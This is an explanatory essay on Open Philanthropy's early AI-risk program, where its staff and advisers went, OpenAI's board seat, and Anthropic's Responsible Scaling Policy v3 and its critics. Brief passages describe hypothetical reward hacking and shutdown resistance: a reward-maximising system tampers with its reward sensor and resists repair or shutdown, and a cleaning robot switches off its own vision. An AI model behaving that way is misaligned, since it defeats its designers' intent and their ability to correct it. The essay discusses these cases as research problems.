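# Where Open Philanthropy's early AI staff and advisers went, and what it meant for AI governance

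## Open Philanthropy's early AI program and the people in it

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaking organization in San Francisco that directed the giving of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2015 it made its first large grant to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, which, according to TIME's profile *Cari Tuna*, few people took seriously at the time. It became the largest funder of work to reduce those risks. About ten people shaped the AI program in its early years, some as employees and others as advisers with jobs elsewhere. Several of them later held senior posts in AI companies, on boards, in think tanks and in government.

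### From GiveWell to AI risk

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. GiveWell looked for charities with proven, cost-effective programs that could use more money. In 2011 it started a side project, GiveWell Labs, for giving that could not meet that standard of proof. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell ran jointly with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The project finished separating from GiveWell in 2017.

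Karnofsky knew about AI risk from the start but doubted it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, an essay from September 2016, he recalled meeting people in 2007 who pointed him to the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was skeptical of its arguments mainly because nobody with obvious expertise endorsed them. He assumed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments but did not bother to make them. In 2012 he published a long critique, in which he guessed that future AI would work more like a tool than like an agent with its own goals.

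Karnofsky changed his mind over the next three years. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and gathered that most of their colleagues had not thought about the question. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it drew wide attention. The prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms weak. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

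Having concluded that credentials could not identify the experts, Open Philanthropy looked to the people who had thought about the subject longest. Most of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good by comparing causes as different as malaria, factory farming and human extinction. The name came into common use around 2013. Karnofsky had once found the movement's members interesting but short on accomplishments. By 2016 he regarded them as the closest thing his organization had to a peer group.

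The first AI grant, of about $1.2 million, went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit running a competition for research proposals, funded mostly by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy then contracted Daniel Dewey to map the field. In May 2016 it announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined the concern as "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more.

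Open Philanthropy justified spending money on so uncertain a prospect by the three criteria it applied to every cause: its importance, how few others worked on it, and whether anything useful could be done. Karnofsky had long doubted the third most, but he explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that conversations about open technical problems had changed his view. Many of those problems belong to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One of his examples was a system that learns by maximizing a reward signal, such as points in a video game. A more capable system with access to the outside world might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist anyone who tries to turn it off or repair it. It would have solved the problem its designers wrote down instead of the one they had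 in mind, and earlier tests might have shown nothing wrong.

### How the grants worked

Helen Toner managed the grant process and described its steps in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. Each possible grant had one staff member in charge, the grant investigator. The investigator first asked why Open Philanthropy should make the grant, what different sums would achieve, who else might fund it, and what could go wrong. Once they had rough answers, the investigator asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest" to the applicant. This promised no money, but both sides then knew that further work was worth their time. The investigator then settled the details with the applicant and sought approval from senior program staff or the leadership.

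In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky counted a 2016 grant as "recommended" once an investigator had proposed it and he and Tuna had agreed. The word also had a legal sense, because from mid-2015 most of the money was held in a donor-advised fund, an account at a separate charity that formally accepts or declines each recommendation.

Open Philanthropy deliberately kept its group of decision-makers small. Toner argued that a few people who knew a subject well could back ideas that a larger committee would reject for lack of evidence that anyone could check. By March 2017 the staff had turned this into a 50/40/10 rule of thumb. Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of a program officer's giving. For up to another 40%, they had only to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% required only basic checks that the grant would not endanger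 Open Philanthropy itself. Karnofsky compared the arrangement to a hedge fund or venture capital firm, where the views of a few leaders drive the strategy. The comparison is fair, but the arrangement had the weakness that its main safeguard was the choice of those individuals and the people they listened to.

A 2016 grant to MIRI shows how the program worked, since Open Philanthropy published an unusually full account of it. Nick Beckstead was the primary investigator. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, a highly theoretical program on how to design reliable reasoning systems. MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them as written papers. Four outside advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) split up the papers, with two reviewing each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided further reviews.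 Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers then spent a day together discussing their findings.

The group was unenthusiastic and compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years. Christiano, who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most favorable of the four. He had collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy asked for newer work partly to keep that collaboration out of the review.

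In the write-up, "we" referred mainly to Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky, so the organization's opinion was largely the opinion of three people. The staff and their advisers shared what they called an intuition that safety research was most promising when it stayed close to cutting-edge work on making AI more capable. That view was a reason to want safety researchers inside the leading AI companies.

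### Staff and advisers

Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were AI researchers who worked or studied elsewhere and whom it consulted on grants and strategy. Unlike employees, they could not investigate or approve grants, and the MIRI write-up distinguishes "technical advisors" from "grant decision-makers". Open Philanthropy used titles loosely. Its *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) also calls Steinhardt a "Science Advisor", and its notes of another conversation, on machine learning, call Amodei, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, a "Scientific Advisor". Full-time employees on the biology side held nearly the same title.

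Advisers had more influence than their lack of a vote suggests. Karnofsky relied on them to work out which technical problems mattered most and how soon transformative AI might come, and his list of promising research directions included an approach from a series of blog posts by Christiano. All four advisers co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper that proposed practical research questions for the field. Within months, Open Philanthropy had stated its interest in funding work on those questions (MIRI 2016). The same four people were therefore helping to write the research agenda and to judge who should get money. This was not improper, because a funder without technical staff needs technical advice, and the paper was public for anyone to criticize.

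When Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, were also OpenAI researchers.

The table gives the roles that the ten held at the time.

| Person | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | | |
| Holden Karnofsky | Executive director; part of his time on AI | Co-founder; AI a major part of his work from 2016 |
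| Nick Beckstead | Program officer for scientific research; part of his time on AI, later head of the technical AI team | Joined around the start of 2015; left in 2021 |
| Helen Toner | Manager of the grant process; part of her time on AI | On staff by April 2016 |
| Daniel Dewey | Program officer for AI risk, full time | Trial work in 2015; program officer by April 2016; left in 2021 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Generalist researcher, including on which social science causes to fund | Joined in 2015 |
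| Catherine Olsson | Senior program associate for AI risk | January 2019 to 2021 |
| **Technical advisers** | | |
| Dario Amodei | Researcher at Baidu, later at OpenAI | Adviser in 2016 and 2017 |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student at Berkeley, later researcher at OpenAI | Consulted by May 2015; adviser in 2016 and 2017 |
| Chris Olah | Researcher at Google Brain | Adviser in 2016 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student at Stanford | Adviser by August 2015, and in 2016 |

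Most of the staff were generalists. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky described Beckstead and Muehlhauser as working on "a variety of things" and warned that putting Beckstead and himself on AI would slow the rest of the organization. Olsson was an exception. Levine (2019) reported in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* that she had been a research engineer at Google Brain and OpenAI, and that one of her first tasks was to interview doctoral students for an AI fellowship. She was therefore helping to choose the field's next members as well as its grantees.

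### A small team with a growing budget

In 2016 the program had one full-time employee, Dewey, and several other people worked on it part of the time. It recommended about $11 million in grants that year, roughly a tenth of everything Open Philanthropy gave. Of that $11 million, $5.56 million went to start a center for AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, $2.4 million went to a machine learning institute in Montreal, and about $2 million went to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Karnofsky reported about $40 million in grants for 2017 in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, but $30 million of it was the OpenAI grant, and the remaining $10 million or so was close to the 2016 total.

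Much of this money was meant to enlarge the field. In a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey conceded that growth might be the wrong strategy, though it at least gave the program something to measure.

The team grew slowly. Olsson joined in 2019 as its second technical specialist, and by about 2020 or 2021 Beckstead was managing Dewey and Olsson, with a fourth colleague, Asya Bergal, working half time. Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson left during 2021. For a while nobody was in charge, and Karnofsky handled the larger technical grants and Bergal the smaller ones until both turned to other work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher already on the staff, began making technical grants in late 2022 and for some months was the only person at Open Philanthropy who did so as a main job.

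Cotra estimated that technical safety grants came to about $25 million in 2022 and a similar sum in roughly the first nine months of 2023. Both figures were well above the yearly totals of the previous several years, when more people had worked on the grants. They understate Open Philanthropy's total AI spending because they leave out AI policy grants, which Muehlhauser's team handled by then. Still, they show that money was never the main constraint. Cotra thought the technical budget could readily double with more staff. Open Philanthropy lacked people whose judgment it trusted, and it had tended to look for them among those it already knew.

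Before joining Open Philanthropy, Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate of MIRI. All three organizations received AI grants in 2015 or 2016. Beckstead also came from the Future of Humanity Institute, and he and Karnofsky shared a house. Karnofsky presented such connections as a strength. He wanted his staff to know everyone who had thought seriously about the risks, because a clumsy funder could easily do harm in the field.

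In his May 2016 essay, Karnofsky listed among his reservations that Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber" in which its closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced its views. His staff had looked for critics by asking 35 AI researchers outside their circle for a conversation. They spoke with 25 and met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected. This is limited reassurance, because a few prominent researchers they considered likely skeptics declined to talk.

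In 2016, an echo chamber could at worst have misdirected about $11 million in grants. The stakes rose as members of the group moved into the companies that build AI and the bodies meant to check them. These moves raise the question of what happens to oversight of a technology when the people who fund, build, study and regulate it come from one small group.

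## Holden Karnofsky: from OpenAI's board to Anthropic's safety policy

Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded in 2015 to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Nine years later Karnofsky was an employee of Anthropic, a direct competitor that his wife and her brother had helped to found, and led the rewriting of its safety policy. In both roles he was trying to influence a leading AI developer from the inside.

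### The case for the OpenAI grant

The grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it saw fit. Karnofsky and one other director were to jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this partnership, expecting it to do more good than the money itself.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the leading AI organizations would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on its risks. It therefore looked for a developer that was aiming at transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Relying largely on its technical advisers, it identified OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. It thought close involvement with one of them would make safety research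 more respectable and open careers to people who wanted to do it. Involvement would also let Open Philanthropy respond to events that nobody could foresee ten years ahead, whereas a grant for one line of research would be useful only if that line turned out to matter.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought developers might have to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement between the two organizations, though it would not have been surprised if new ones arose.

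Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He meant to press for alignment research where promising work existed, intensive study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. All of these would add to OpenAI's work without limiting what it might build or release.

Open Philanthropy also wrote down that it would judge the partnership by whether it had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and how far the two agreed on the main risks. It planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal.

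Some partial answers have come out informally. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, quotes Karnofsky telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time for OpenAI. He acknowledged that some people believe OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. In another forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a now anonymous commenter who had gone back to the correspondence wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that it is hard to show what any one director changed, and that legal limits might apply to what anyone could share. These accounts describe what Karnofsky tried to do, but they do not settle Open Philanthropy's first question, whether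 OpenAI acted differently because of him.

### The shared house and Hoffman's criticism

Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that Amodei and Christiano, the two OpenAI researchers who advised it, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. They later married. On the same page, Open Philanthropy gave "informal relationships" between its staff and OpenAI's as one reason to expect productive communication.

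The ties probably helped people talk, but they also created a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisers about the grant but did not specify whether Amodei and Christiano were among them, and a recommendation normally needed Karnofsky's agreement. Open Philanthropy disclosed the conflict but did not say what anyone had done about it.

The blogger Ben Hoffman objected to the bargain itself in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He reasoned that if the sum was too small to mean much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else. He thought it was getting an endorsement, because by taking a board seat as a material supporter, the best-known funder of AI safety was vouching for a company that also made AI more capable. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which strengthened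 the endorsement and made the other grantees look minor.

The commenter who had gone through the correspondence disputed a related charge, that OpenAI had sold the seat to raise money, saying that Altman had offered it as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to decline. The commenter also thought it was wrong to suppose that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. If both points are right, Open Philanthropy bears little blame for OpenAI's growth. But they do not rebut Hoffman's argument, which assumes that OpenAI hardly needed the money. A better reply is Open Philanthropy's own reasoning that a say in the governance of a possible leader in AI could outweigh the downside of endorsing it, provided the director could use the seat to change something.

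### On the board until 2021

The seat gave Karnofsky a large share of the votes on a small board. When Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI listed the remaining directors as Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Altman and Karnofsky, the only one of the four who had not helped found the organization. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit and took $1 billion from Microsoft, so its directors went from supervising a research charity to controlling a business.

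OpenAI had explained Musk's departure partly as avoiding a future conflict with Tesla's own work on AI. Karnofsky soon had a more direct conflict. His wife, Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with Dario Amodei and several colleagues, so he was a director of one AI company and married to an executive of a competitor. Recusing himself from particular decisions would hardly have solved the problem, since almost anything OpenAI's board discussed could be useful to a rival. Karnofsky left the board that year. The conflict alone was reason enough to leave, though he may have had others. Helen Toner, his former colleague at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year.

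### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

In March 2023 Karnofsky began a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI risk directly. That year he worked with METR on an idea they called the responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company would state in advance which model abilities would be dangerous and what protections they would require. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities and began as a team at Christiano's nonprofit ARC. In 2024 Karnofsky became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and wrote a paper on the same idea.

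Karnofsky (2026) recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began to spend a lot of time advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, which would be about autumn 2024, while he was still at Carnegie. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 with the policy as his main task, and advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out. By February he was pushing for a fundamental revision. The revision took a year, and he was still working on the policy when Anthropic released the new version in February 2026.

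### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In it, the company promised stricter safeguards if a model gained certain dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3, it explained that the original policy had sorted these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 called for stronger defenses than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill them in once it knew more.

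In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, was still described as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

The policy allowed exceptions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, compare its successive versions. They point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and said Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent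 ones, or was about to. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic reached ASL-3 in May 2025. Karnofsky believes that without something like the RSP it would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The work required filters that blocked dangerous requests, and many busy teams had to accept the cost and the complaints from customers. A public goal backed by the leadership got them to cooperate. In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, according to the company's log of changes to the policy (2026). Anthropic said the dangers in question did not call for protection against such people.

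### What version 3 changed

Version 3 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic dropped the general promise to stop when its safeguards were inadequate and divided the policy into two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second covers what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

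The lists differ most for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing it would not make anyone, including teams backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, central logs of its AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble, regular alignment tests of its models, and better attempts to break its own safeguards. It keeps its ASL-3 protections in all cases.

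Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained. So neither promise would apply if even one careless competitor were near the front of the field.

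Two regular publications replace the old threat of a halt. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and the company grades itself on them in public. By April 2026 Anthropic had reported meeting two of them, launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The launch was an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

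The Risk Reports matter more. Every three to six months, Anthropic must describe the dangers of its public models, and of any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors would impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can choose board members, must also approve.

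The February version required outside review only if the report covered a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, and the public version omitted so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. But in July, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* specified that a model would not meet the first condition if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. This change makes the automatic requirement harder to trigger and leaves more to the trustees' initiative.

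### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky argues first that the old policy relied on tests showing that a model was plainly dangerous, which never happened. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models gave little help to people trying to make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". A company that stopped development there would fall behind without being able to persuade governments that it had a good reason, and he thought most people would accuse it of raising a false alarm.

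Karnofsky's next concern was ASL-4 and ASL-5, which people generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the abilities that called for those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defenses in that time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the company's work so tightly that it had a similar effect. He did not think a pause would make the world safer if others kept going, and he was sure that some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity. He did not rule out a pause, and has a private document on the circumstances that might call for one.

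The most revealing part of Karnofsky's account is how the policy affected Anthropic's own judgment. Staff knew the policy would force a halt, which could badly damage the company, if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not crossed one. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he was a senior insider reporting that commercial interest bore on its assessments of danger. Anthropic could have relieved the pressure by handing the judgment to outsiders or by making less depend on it, and version 3 of the policy mainly does the second.

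From this he concluded that targets work best when a company can reach them. Defending against jailbreaks was hard but possible, and people organized themselves around it. The ASL-4 goals were so far off that teams could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope they helped.

### Objections

The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic should not keep a promise in place if it would not honor it, and thanked the company for admitting this in advance. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that its later promises would carry less weight as a result. He also thought the policy had changed more than Anthropic admitted, because the old exception applied when another developer reached a dangerous threshold first, whereas Anthropic was now willing to get there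 first itself. He thought the old policy had force because breaking a promise would be publicly embarrassing, and that falling short of a list of aspirations would be much less so.

Accounts differ on how firm the promise had been. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He had told them he thought such protection was unachievable. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had earlier rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger now answered that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, another employee, Drake Thomas,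 conceded that many staff had shown poor judgment in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. Habryka and Thomas both exempted Karnofsky from their criticism because they had found him consistent.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another commenter pointed out that California and New York, which now require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, also require developers to follow them. If the law holds a company to its own policy, the company can loosen its legal duties by loosening the policy. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance document, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic writes that document too. Several people also objected to Karnofsky treating weak political support for regulation as a fact to work around. One of them, I.M.J. McInnis, argued that Anthropic's leaders could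 help create that support by saying publicly that a worldwide pause was possible and desirable.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative but came to a more favorable view. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. If it had left the promise to pause in its policy and later used the exception, it would have had an incentive to play down how much danger its own models added, so they preferred an open change of policy. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other leading company produced in a structured way. Their practical reservations were that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. They thought it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board's consent before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also worried that other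 companies that had copied the first RSP might now copy its weakening and skip the new reports.

Version 3 is easier to defend as a description of Anthropic's likely behavior than as a restraint on it. The old promise would have been most valuable in exactly the circumstances Karnofsky describes, when the evidence is unclear and stopping is expensive. Chris Painter of METR, which had developed the idea with Karnofsky, liked the new emphasis on public reporting but worried that danger might now rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

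### His earlier writing and his family's interest

Karnofsky's Carnegie paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, described promises by developers to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay their work if needed to do so. A LessWrong commenter cited the paper against him, along with *We're Not Ready*, an essay in which he had hoped for wide agreement that "pausing under certain conditions would be good".

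He replied that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation and had generally included escape clauses. The Carnegie paper supports his account, since it suggested that a company might stop complying if a developer outside the arrangement came close to building more capable models. In 2023, when by his account the prospects for strong laws were near their peak, he had hoped that company policies would set a minimum for those laws. He now concedes that he and METR overestimated both the tests and the political will.

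So he has not reversed his view on whether a careful company should stop while others race ahead, but the default has changed. In the Carnegie paper, a developer delays unless competition justifies continuing, whereas under version 3 Anthropic continues unless it is far ahead or all its serious competitors are careful too.

One commenter on LessWrong was astonished that people could write at such length about the change without mentioning money. Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and so did Karnofsky through his marriage. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the company had filed to do so. Karnofsky can fairly answer that he favored escape clauses before he worked at Anthropic, but his wife was already one of its leaders when he wrote about them, so he had a conflict of interest even then. He then led the removal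 of a promise that could have cost his family a great deal. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Since the chief executive is Karnofsky's brother-in-law, independent scrutiny had to come from others in that process.

Anthropic sets a stricter standard for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, including family ties, romantic ties and shared homes. A rule like that would have disqualified Karnofsky from reviewing OpenAI in 2017, when he lived with two of its researchers. He acknowledges that reviewers who meet this standard may be hard to find, because many Anthropic employees share social circles with AI safety researchers and could become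 major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviews.

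## Dario Amodei: from adviser to head of Anthropic

Dario Amodei once advised Karnofsky and later, as Anthropic's chief executive, put Karnofsky's new safety policy to the company's board. By November 2026, investors valued the company he headed at $1.5 trillion.

### The adviser and "Concrete Problems"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled starting out as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, some of which had affected him and his family. He switched to AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up that work. He worked at Baidu, then Google Brain, and joined OpenAI in 2016.

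As an adviser he mainly judged technical work, such as MIRI's papers. The best-known work from this period is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the four advisers wrote with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. The paper deals with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behavior caused by the poor design of a machine learning system. Its running example is a cleaning robot. If its designers reward the robot only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase on the way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. People cannot check every room it cleans, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. It should try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and it should be cautious when habits learned in an office may not suit a factory.

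Researchers could study all of these problems on existing systems. That made the paper useful to people who found Bostrom's scenarios far-fetched, because they could work on safety without first accepting a view about superintelligence.

The paper's links to Open Philanthropy went beyond its four advisers. The authors thanked Karnofsky, Beckstead and Dewey for discussions and comments, so the program's staff had commented on the research agenda before they offered to fund work on it. The Future of Life Institute's research competition, which Open Philanthropy had helped to finance, supported Christiano's work on the paper.

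### OpenAI and the split

At OpenAI, Amodei first led work on safety. In 2017 he, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could learn a task from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behavior and chose the better one, and the system inferred its goal from their choices. Nobody had to write a formula for the reward, the step the cleaning robot's designers had got wrong. AI companies later used versions of this method to train their chatbots.

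Amodei rose to research director and then vice president of research as OpenAI turned to large language models. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and others reported that such models improved predictably with more data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI acted on that finding with GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, released the year before. Tom Brown was the first author of the May 2020 paper describing GPT-3, and Amodei was the last, a position that often marks the senior researcher.

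Amodei's seniority at OpenAI rested on this work, which is enough to explain it without his advisory role. It also complicates his reputation as a safety researcher, because the scaling results gave every company in the field a reason to build larger models.

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Amodei was leaving. It expected him and a handful of colleagues to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. They founded Anthropic early the next year. The seven co-founders were Amodei, his sister Daniela, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Olah and Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work. Amodei and Olah had been two of Open Philanthropy's four early technical advisers.

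In his 2026 essay, Amodei traced Anthropic to his belief that the chance of an AI disaster was not fixed, as people often implied, but depended on how carefully developers trained and tested their systems and whether they would hold one back when something looked wrong. He thought a company that did these things well could also make other companies' models safer, if they copied it.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei explained why he had left OpenAI rather than try to make it more careful. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people one trusted and pursue one's own. He denied that the group had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling products. He had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman, gives more weight to personal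 conflict between the Amodeis and OpenAI's leaders.

These accounts are compatible, since the character of a company's leaders is a safety question for anyone who expects them to control a dangerous technology. The accounts fit less well with the popular story that idealists left OpenAI because it had become commercial. Although OpenAI had predicted that Anthropic would concentrate on research, Anthropic was selling access to its own models by 2023.

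### Moskovitz's stake

Anthropic's first large funding round closed in May 2021. Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024) puts the total at $124.6 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety work, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz was among the investors. Moskovitz also became a board observer, a role that allows someone to attend meetings but not vote.

Moskovitz and Tuna invested personally, and Open Philanthropy was not a party to the deal. Still, from 2021 the largest funders of AI safety nonprofits owned part of a company that those nonprofits would study, advise and sometimes criticize.

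Amodei's years as an adviser probably help explain this investment. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's own grantmaker, had relied on Amodei's judgment, and its head had married Amodei's co-founder. Anthropic had no product yet, and few investors could have known its founders so well. But the connection explains little about what Anthropic became. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) counted $141 billion raised by October 2026, and the 2021 round was less than a thousandth of that. Amazon and Google supplied far larger sums and did not need a recommendation from Open Philanthropy. The people who had built GPT-3 would very likely have found backers without the connection, though perhaps not backers who cared as much about safety.

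The stake is now worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz and Tuna moved it into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling the shares, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

The transfer removes the couple's private interest in Anthropic's share price. Whether it removes the wider conflict depends on how the nonprofit spends the money. If it funds AI safety work, the budgets of some of Anthropic's critics may depend on Anthropic's value. Outsiders cannot check how it spends the money while its name is undisclosed.

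### The FTX money

A second early investor, Sam Bankman-Fried, came out of effective altruism but not Open Philanthropy. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and put $500 million from his businesses into Anthropic, most of the $580 million round that Anthropic announced in April 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the lawyers who took it over gained control of a stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic.

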